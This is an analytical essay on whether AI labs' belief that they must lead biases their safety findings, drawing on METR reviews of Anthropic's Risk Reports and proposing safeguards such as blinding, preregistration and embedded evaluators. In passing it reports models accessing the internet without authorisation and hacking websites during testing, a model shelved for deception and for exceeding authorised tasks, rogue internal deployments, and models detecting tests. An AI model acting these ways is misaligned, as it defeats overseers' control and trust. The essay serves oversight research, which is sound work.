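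METR classed the wording and the follow-ups as minor issues, and the choice of answers as a significant one. But the wording, the follow-ups and the miscounted answer all made the model look less capable. This is the best public evidence of a finding skewed in the lab's favor.

This is still far from proof of bias, partly because the finding was probably right. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of science. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic had also disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model.

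Anthropic also had little to gain from a reassuring answer. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write a detailed case for how it had dealt with the most pressing risks from misaligned models, but it had already promised to write a sabotage report, which covers similar ground, for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and thought it mostly presented its evidence clearly. With so little at stake, a hurried survey by people who hadn't designed many surveys is a plausible explanation.

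### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the speed of its progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Outsiders later learned that its central estimate in the private version of the Risk Report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above 2.

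METR, which had calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private report, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because if an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, there is an almost even chance that the true figure is at least 2. Anthropic had some reason to put the chance lower, but a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that the figure was well below two.

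The public version did express some doubt, however. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvements in its models. Most of the relevant researchers at METR, who had seen the private evidence, leaned towards Anthropic's conclusion about the models it had in July. Their complaint was more about how Anthropic presented a close finding than about the finding itself.

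METR then made its own assessment of Anthropic's speed in October, using internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. On a score that combines many benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing one assumption about task difficulty could move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

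Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the private evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

An earlier change to the threshold turned out to matter a great deal. In February 2026 Anthropic had defined it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. People could read this as doubling the speed at which models improve or as doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant the speed at which models improve. That is much harder to achieve, for reasons Cotra's calculation makes clear:

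- Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of the amount of work. Two to three times as many discoveries then require 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as much work.
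- The easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes more work still. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But if it is even roughly right, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold based on doubling its researchers' productivity long before the debate over the 1.97 figure.

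Anthropic chose the more lenient reading a few months before the threshold began to matter in practice. It was also the better reading, since "two years of progress" describes a change in technology more naturally than it describes somebody's productivity. Anthropic says it had meant this all along. The episode was quite possibly an honest clarification, though it looks like a convenient change of criteria.

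Anthropic also changed its August answer. In early November it wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and later that month it found that it had met it. A lab determined to avoid the finding could have disputed the measurements for much longer. But METR had by then published a figure of about 2.

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.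 Brinsa quotes a similar reply from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### METR's questions about misalignment

Two weeks before its November reports, METR published a review of another part of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz's summary was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or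 redacted any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's argument and was least convinced by the claim that the company would notice if a model were planning something serious. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would have to think about its plans a great deal, so monitoring would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

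Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections in the report and then kept its conclusions unchanged. That would be natural for people who were confident of the answer before they began. But Anthropic also leaned towards caution in the same section. Its individual claims implied that the risk was "very low", but it rated the risk "low" because it might have been wrong about some of them. Mowshowitz thought this was correct. He had expected to find at least as many mistakes, and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all.

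### Close calls in biology and cybersecurity

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons and not just known ones. The company had revised this threshold in May, saying it wanted to track the danger better. Mowshowitz noted that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. For example, a model that made existing experts much faster without replacing them might not cross the threshold.

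Six months is a much longer gap than the eight days before the release of Opus 4. Narrowing the criterion affected the finding only if the old wording would have led to a different one, which nobody has shown. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agreed with the finding in his November commentary on the model, though he doubted that such tests would give any warning of a sudden jump in ability.

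He has a plausible theory of how labs generally treat their thresholds. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, he expects the lab to act as if it had. He dislikes labs ignoring crossed thresholds because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold shouldn't count. Still, he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what looked like good decisions about which models to release and when.

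OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 fits the cautious half of his theory. The company tightened its security and paused some work even though the evidence that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity was inconclusive. A lab that wanted to avoid disruption could have cited that uncertainty as a reason not to act.

The finding didn't hold OpenAI back for long, though. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had released Astra to the public by early September. OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, three weeks after the finding. A lab can be entirely honest about a danger and still decide to press on, so any influence of the mission rationale at OpenAI that month would probably show in its decisions.

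### Decisions that cost speed

OpenAI gave up more in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision may have set the company back only several weeks, though it was competing intensely with Anthropic at the time. Here, staff at a frontier lab reached an inconvenient finding about their own product, and the company acted on it.

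Anthropic's best-known sacrifice was restricting its Mythos models to a small group of partners until June 2026. It went further with a model known only as Model 2, which it planned to use only inside the company. The August report described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suggests that the company may have withheld Model 2 because it was too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to competitors.

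Withholding a model from customers costs money, so these choices are good evidence that revenue doesn't decide everything at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about the mission rationale. A lab can stay at the frontier without selling its best model if its own researchers keep using it. Someone who cared only about keeping Anthropic ahead might approve of restricting Model 2, since rivals can't learn from a model they have no access to.

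The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is a better test, because it slows down the next model. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably this small partly because Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

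The delay's strength as evidence of Anthropic's priorities depends on how much of their lead its leaders expected to lose when they chose it. If they expected to lose six weeks, they took a serious risk for the sake of safety, but if they expected to lose only a few days, even a strong believer in staying ahead could have agreed to the delay without much difficulty.

These were all decisions about what to do. They make it less likely that the labs' leaders would knowingly distort a finding to move faster. They are weaker evidence about unconscious bias, because a person can make sacrifices for safety and still read an ambiguous test result too hopefully.

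### What Jacob Coxon saw

Coxon had good reason to report a distorted finding if he knew of one. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and when he resigned in September 2026 he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would, which is the mission rationale he had just rejected.

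Yet according to Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He said he was worried about the future, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this can help justify pushing ahead.

His first statement is more credible because it didn't help his case. He also gave up a lot by leaving after four months, since staff had to stay six before they owned any of their shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, which gave him some financial interest in a competitor, but someone trying to damage Anthropic for profit would have been unlikely to volunteer that he had seen no compromise.

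On the other hand, four months is a short time, and nothing in his account suggests that he helped write or review a Risk Report. He might have noticed if the company had openly overruled its safety staff, but he would have been much less likely to notice if somebody had asked 16 colleagues a leading question.

The remark about paranoia is tentative. Like Zarkesh's worry, it concerns how people at Anthropic judge their rivals. It is hard to tell whether people there are too afraid. Coxon had worked at both companies and could compare them directly, but he apparently knew no more about Chinese labs than his colleagues did.

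### Mission or money?

Samuel Marks, one of the senior researchers who backed up Coxon's warning, wrote that companies keep building AI out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He gave both reasons together, and the public record doesn't allow anyone to separate them. For almost every choice, there is a believable explanation based on the mission, another based on money and a third based on an honest reading of the evidence:

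| Choice | Mission | Money | Honest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | A disaster would discredit the careful lab | A disaster would drive customers away | Nobody could rule out the danger |
| Anthropic's staff survey leans towards reassurance | Crossing the threshold might slow the careful lab | Crossing it might slow sales | The model really wasn't capable enough |
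| Anthropic redacts METR's evidence | Careless rivals would speed up | Rivals would copy valuable methods | Some research is dangerous to publish |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A careful lab should set an example | Customers don't want a deceptive assistant | The model failed its tests |
| Anthropic finds that it has met the research threshold | The finding supports its call for the whole industry to slow down | Investors like fast progress, and can sue over what a company hides | The measurements had reached about 2 |

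White's letter is an example of the difficulty. In one sentence, White describes the redacted information as highly commercially sensitive and as something that could accelerate other developers. White may well have meant both. A company that thinks its rivals are dangerous will see protecting its secrets as a public service, but it would also want to protect them for commercial reasons.

The stricter finding in November is hard to interpret because financial incentives may have favoured it. An assessor at a company about to sell shares might have been expected to avoid an alarming conclusion, but telling investors that AI has doubled the company's rate of progress is also a sales pitch, and leaving it out of the prospectus could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

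The two motives are also hard to separate in the people who make these judgments. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Nolan, it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. Many people who believe Anthropic should lead have become rich because of its lead, and the company needs a lot of money to stay at the frontier. An employee who worries about falling behind can't easily tell whether the worry is about humanity or the share price, and may never have had to choose between them.

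To tell the motives apart, researchers would need cases in which only one of them changed. The listing might provide some, because it suddenly made it much easier for staff to sell their shares but presumably didn't change their opinion of OpenAI. If Anthropic's findings in close cases became more lenient afterwards, money would be the more likely cause. But the models are also changing quickly, so a later finding might differ because it concerns a more dangerous model.

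Comparing Google DeepMind with a company that sells little except AI might also help. Staff at both can believe equally strongly that their own lab should lead, but the value of Google DeepMind employees' shares depends on all of Google's business and much less on when one model is released. If Google DeepMind's close findings leaned as far towards proceeding as the other company's, belief would look like a more important cause than financial interest. Nobody has made that comparison, and it might not show much yet because so few close findings are public.

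## Which safeguards would reduce the threat?

The most useful safeguard, and one of the easiest to adopt, is probably to have assessors estimate a danger without mentioning rivals, and have someone else decide, on the record, how much the rivals matter. Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that colleagues with a shared mission overlook, although they have their own commitments, and Anthropic can still keep much of their evidence secret. Limits that bind every lab would go further, because staff would have less reason to fear a delay if their rivals had to wait too. No lab seems to have published a test of whether these safeguards make its findings more accurate, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

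Rules about shares and bonuses are worth having, but they deal with the self-interest threat and would leave a committed believer's judgment unchanged.

### Keeping rivals out of the finding

Suppose the assessor puts the chance of danger at 30%, and her lab's board will accept up to 25%. Under a strict separation, she reports 30% in a document that doesn't mention competitors, and the board receives it unedited. The board then writes a second document explaining which rival it is worried about, how long that rival would lead and how much harm this would do. The board had previously put that harm at 20 units. To release the model, it would now have to argue for at least 25, and anyone who read the document later could ask why the estimate had risen.

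This stops people from counting the rival twice. It does nothing if the assessor's hopes have already lowered her sincere estimate to 20%, so a lab also needs other measures.

Anthropic partly separates assessing risk from deciding whether to accept it. Its Risk Reports discuss absolute risk separately from the comparison with competitors, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the whole report. Under the current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal criticism of it only after those two have approved it. Sending the experts' draft to the board and the Trust when it goes to the executives would take almost no extra work, and would let them see what the executives changed. OpenAI separates the roles more clearly by having one group recommend and another decide, though the recommendation still mixes facts with a view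 of how much risk is acceptable.

Government agencies have long faced this problem. In 1983 the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* advised regulators to keep assessing a risk distinct from deciding what to do about it. It also advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation, because they need to know which questions the decision-makers face. This advice was based on expert opinion rather than an experiment, but the warning against a separate organisation applies to labs too. An assessor who never talks to the people planning a release could spend a month on a danger that a new safeguard has already dealt with.

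### Settling the rules before the results

A team that fixes its criteria in advance can't rerun a test until it likes the answer, or respond to an alarming result by narrowing "basic training" to exclude people with master's degrees. Psychology has some evidence that this matters. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal accepts the plan of a study before anyone has the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is very large.

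Anthropic specified its tests beforehand until October 2024. Its reasons for stopping were that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons. For example, a lab that had committed in 2023 to a particular biology test would have learned very little from it by 2026.

A lab can commit to a procedure in advance even when it can't do the same for the test itself. Before Anthropic surveyed 16 colleagues about Claude Opus 4.6, it could have decided to send follow-up questions to all of them, whatever they answered, which would have meant eleven more messages. A lab could also promise to report its next finding under both the old and new wording whenever it rewords a threshold. METR did something similar with its own review of the February Risk Report, publishing the original and updated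 versions with an explanation of the differences, which let readers judge the changes for themselves.

### Assessors who don't know the convenient answer

Medical researchers often don't tell the person judging a patient's recovery whether that patient got the drug. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which assessors who knew and assessors who didn't judged the same outcomes. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of a good or bad outcome by 36% on average. They did so by misjudging only a few patients in each trial, presumably the borderline ones.

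A lab could copy this fairly easily for the trial with 40 volunteers. Graders would receive 40 plans, and neither they nor whoever checked the volunteers' backgrounds would know which volunteers had used the new model. Nobody could search for errors only in the inconvenient successes, because nobody could tell which those were. For automated tests, the lab could mix in transcripts from older models under code names. The main drawback is that the lab would need a second team to prepare the material, and graders may still recognise a model's style.

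Blinding would hardly work for deciding whether AI has doubled the speed of research, because assessors have to interview the people whose work they are judging and everyone knows the threshold. The labs' frameworks don't appear to require blinding even where it would work.

### A person who argues for delay

If all of a lab's reviewers hope for the same answer, the lab can assign one of them to argue against it. In a study by Babcock and colleagues, bargainers became much less biased when they listed the weaknesses of their own case. An assigned critic would make sure that someone at the lab writes such a list.

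A critic who doesn't believe their own argument may not achieve much. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one told to play devil's advocate. Colleagues can discount an objection if they know its author is paid to object. But competitive debaters came to believe an assigned position after 15 minutes of preparation, so an employee who spent two months building the case for delay might well come to believe it. The critic would then probably overstate the danger, which does little harm if the board knows what the critic's job is.

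Anthropic asks staff for comments on each draft report, "focusing on identifying potential methodological weaknesses", but its policy doesn't assign anyone to argue for delay. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. These rules protect employees who think the company has broken its policy, but an employee who thinks the risk is 30%, rather than the 20% given in the report, has no breach to report.

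Publishing the disagreement would help that person and show readers that a finding was close. A lab might report that eleven assessors put the chance of danger below 10% and five put it above 30%, and include the reasons the five gave. But publication can also discourage dissent. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage (2008) found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish the transcripts. A lab could reduce this problem by publishing the estimates and reasons without names.

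### What Anthropic's trust can ask for

Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trust regularly on its models and their risks.

The trust's power to ask for an outside review matters most when a finding is close. Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. An assessor who decides that a model is just below the threshold therefore also removes the duty to have an outsider check that decision, but the trust can still ask for a review.

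In a full review, the reviewer receives an almost unredacted report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions are justified. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. The timing is a weakness because the executives have already approved the report by then, and it mostly concerns models that the company is already using or selling. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but hasn't promised to.

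How much a reviewer can find depends on the material it can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the problems with the staff survey because it could ask for the questionnaire.

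### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who sees only a finished report has to trust that its authors looked in the right places. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

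According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly in October. By then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

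Boero (2026) reported in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic may redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This protects the public from being misled about the conclusion, but it leaves people who doubt METR's judgment with little to check.

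METR took no payment for this work. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

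The two evaluators have nearly opposite weaknesses. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it makes money when they trust models like Claude, but few people suspect its consultants of believing that Anthropic must win for humanity's sake. METR has no such commercial interest, but its staff move in the same circles as the people they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for auditors would require many of METR's staff to recuse themselves, and also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

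The last of these objections is the most serious. A company that sincerely believes a delay would be dangerous might also come to believe that its evaluator had become unreasonable, and end the arrangement. Anthropic could reduce this risk by signing a multi-year contract that only the trust could end early. Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement, so the staffing complaint may be somewhat out of date, but six people are still very few for a company of more than 5,000.

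In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries about a more basic problem, which is that auditors have no standard to check claims against. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and labs rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop such standards if the public has to rely on experts' private judgment, and wants labs to publish the evidence itself. This would also be the best protection against biased reviewers, because people with other biases could examine the same data. The drawback is that rivals would learn from the evidence, which is also the reason Anthropic gives for its redactions. An assessor who believes the rivals are careless will probably overestimate that harm.

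Some evidence suggests that embedded evaluation works. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how far the company's July models were from the threshold, and Anthropic moved closer to METR's position within weeks, though it might have done so anyway.

OpenAI and Google have also given METR access, apparently without as permanent an arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered both companies as well as Anthropic and Meta, and METR thanked all four for more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR also reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, its openly available models, in October 2025, and evaluated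 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026.

A review of several labs at once could help staff test the mission rationale, which depends on the claim that one lab is more careful than its likely replacement. Staff usually have to judge this claim from gossip and press releases, but an evaluator who has worked inside four companies could tell them whether it is true.

### Reviewers have causes too

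Someone who has spent years campaigning for a slowdown faces an advocacy threat as real as a lab employee's. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear that AI could cause human extinction. METR is therefore open to criticism both for being too friendly with the labs and for belonging to a community that wants to slow them down. Both criticisms could be right, since many people in that community work at Anthropic.

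In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside reviewers, known as Team B, reassess its secret evidence on the Soviet Union. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, and most of its members thought the agency was too relaxed about the Soviets. The panel found that the agency had underestimated the threat, but several of the panel's own estimates turned out to be much too high. When it found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new kind of submarine-detection system, it suggested that they might have deployed one that nobody had noticed. A reviewer who was sure that an AI model was dangerous could similarly suggest that a reassuring test had missed the danger, especially since models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

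Outside reviewers may also know less than the lab's own staff. Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model every day and have a feel for what it gets wrong, which a visitor can't quickly get from fifteen interviews. More time and access can close some of that gap, but people who have studied the subject long enough to be useful have usually formed opinions about it, so a lab that accepted only reviewers without opinions would get inexperienced ones.

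One safeguard is to put people with different commitments on the same panel. Suppose an unbiased assessor would put the risk at 30%, while a reviewer who wants the lab to lead says 22% and one who wants a pause says 45%. Their average, 33.5%, is closer to the unbiased estimate than either, but only because their errors are of similar size, which nobody would know in practice. The 23-point gap is more useful to the board than the average because it shows that the decision is close.

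The panel probably won't agree. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about two months discussing whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their estimates hardly moved, and the final medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. A panel would have an easier question, because it would judge one model's test results instead of the rest of the century. Even so, it would probably be better to ask each member for a separate written estimate before any discussion than to make them negotiate a joint one.

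Reviewers could also disclose their views before they see the evidence. Anthropic's rules for reviewers cover money and close personal relationships but not beliefs. Three questions would fill most of the gap: whether the reviewer wants this lab to stay ahead, whether they support a pause, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Disclosure alone has a poor record. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more if the estimates came out high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners allowed for it far too little. Lab boards would probably do no better at correcting an enthusiast's estimate. The disclosures would be more useful to whoever chooses the panel, because they would show whether everyone on it wanted the same thing.

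### Limits that bind rivals too

All these measures try to stop the belief from affecting a finding. Another approach is to make the belief matter less. In the earlier example, the lab accepted a 25% risk because waiting would let a careless rival lead, a loss of 20 units. If the rival had to wait as well, that loss would fall towards zero, and the highest risk the lab would accept would fall towards 5%. An assessor who cared only about the mission would also have little reason to understate the risk, because an alarming finding would no longer put a worse lab in the lead.

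In November 2026 the leading labs made rival proposals of this kind. Amodei outlined a law with five parts: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of frontier development. He presented several of Anthropic's actions as first steps, including a training delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

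His proposal leaves part of the mission rationale standing. He still thinks that a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Under a purely American law, staff could stop worrying about OpenAI and carry on worrying about China. (Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, so its members would be obvious candidates for one side of a mixed panel.)

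According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to show adequate safeguards before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that the limits could depend partly on perplexity (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

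Testers work out perplexity from a model's predictions of a text. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), they take the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and calculate −ln *p*. The average of these numbers is the loss, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4. This means it would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

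This is attractive as a protection against advocacy because the number comes from a calculation, not a survey of 16 colleagues. That makes it more like the auditor's cash balance than the boiler claims. A lab can also forecast it before training the model.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thought that labs could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. For instance, a lab could stop the first stage just short of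 the limit and use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning.

Under Pachocki's limits, as Kaplan describes them, a lab may cross a limit once its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a certain milestone. Measuring perplexity would show whether the lab had reached the limit, but its staff would still have to make the difficult judgment of whether their monitoring was good enough to cross it. Anyone who feared falling behind would be tempted to overrate the monitoring.

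Each lab may also prefer the kind of limit that suits it. Suppose one lab's models score 110 on some measure of ability and another's score 100. A ceiling of 115 lets the second lab catch up while the first waits at the ceiling. A speed limit of 10 points a year keeps the leader 10 points ahead for as long as the limit lasts. The lab that is behind should therefore prefer ceilings, and the leader should prefer speed limits. Anthropic, which says it had a lead of several months early in 2026, has proposed a speed limit, and OpenAI has proposed ceilings. Both proposals fit the labs' self-interest, but each also has a sensible argument behind it, and the people making them may never have made this calculation. Before anyone votes on a limit, a neutral body could score every lab on several measures and publish where each proposed limit would leave them.

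Anthropic's own policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Three proposals in the US Congress would move in that direction. As the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would do:

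- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

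Requiring a regulator's approval before release would address Gyges's complaint about authority, since a lab can't dismiss a regulator. It would also mean that the final decision no longer belonged to people who have staked their careers on one lab's success. But the regulator would still depend heavily on tests that the lab had designed and run, so it could accept an optimistic finding unchallenged unless the government's evaluators did their own evaluations.

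Officials might also hold a national version of the same belief. The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business, and an official there who thinks the United States must beat China has much the same reason to interpret a borderline finding favorably as a researcher who thinks Anthropic must beat OpenAI. None of the three proposals was law by early December 2026, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
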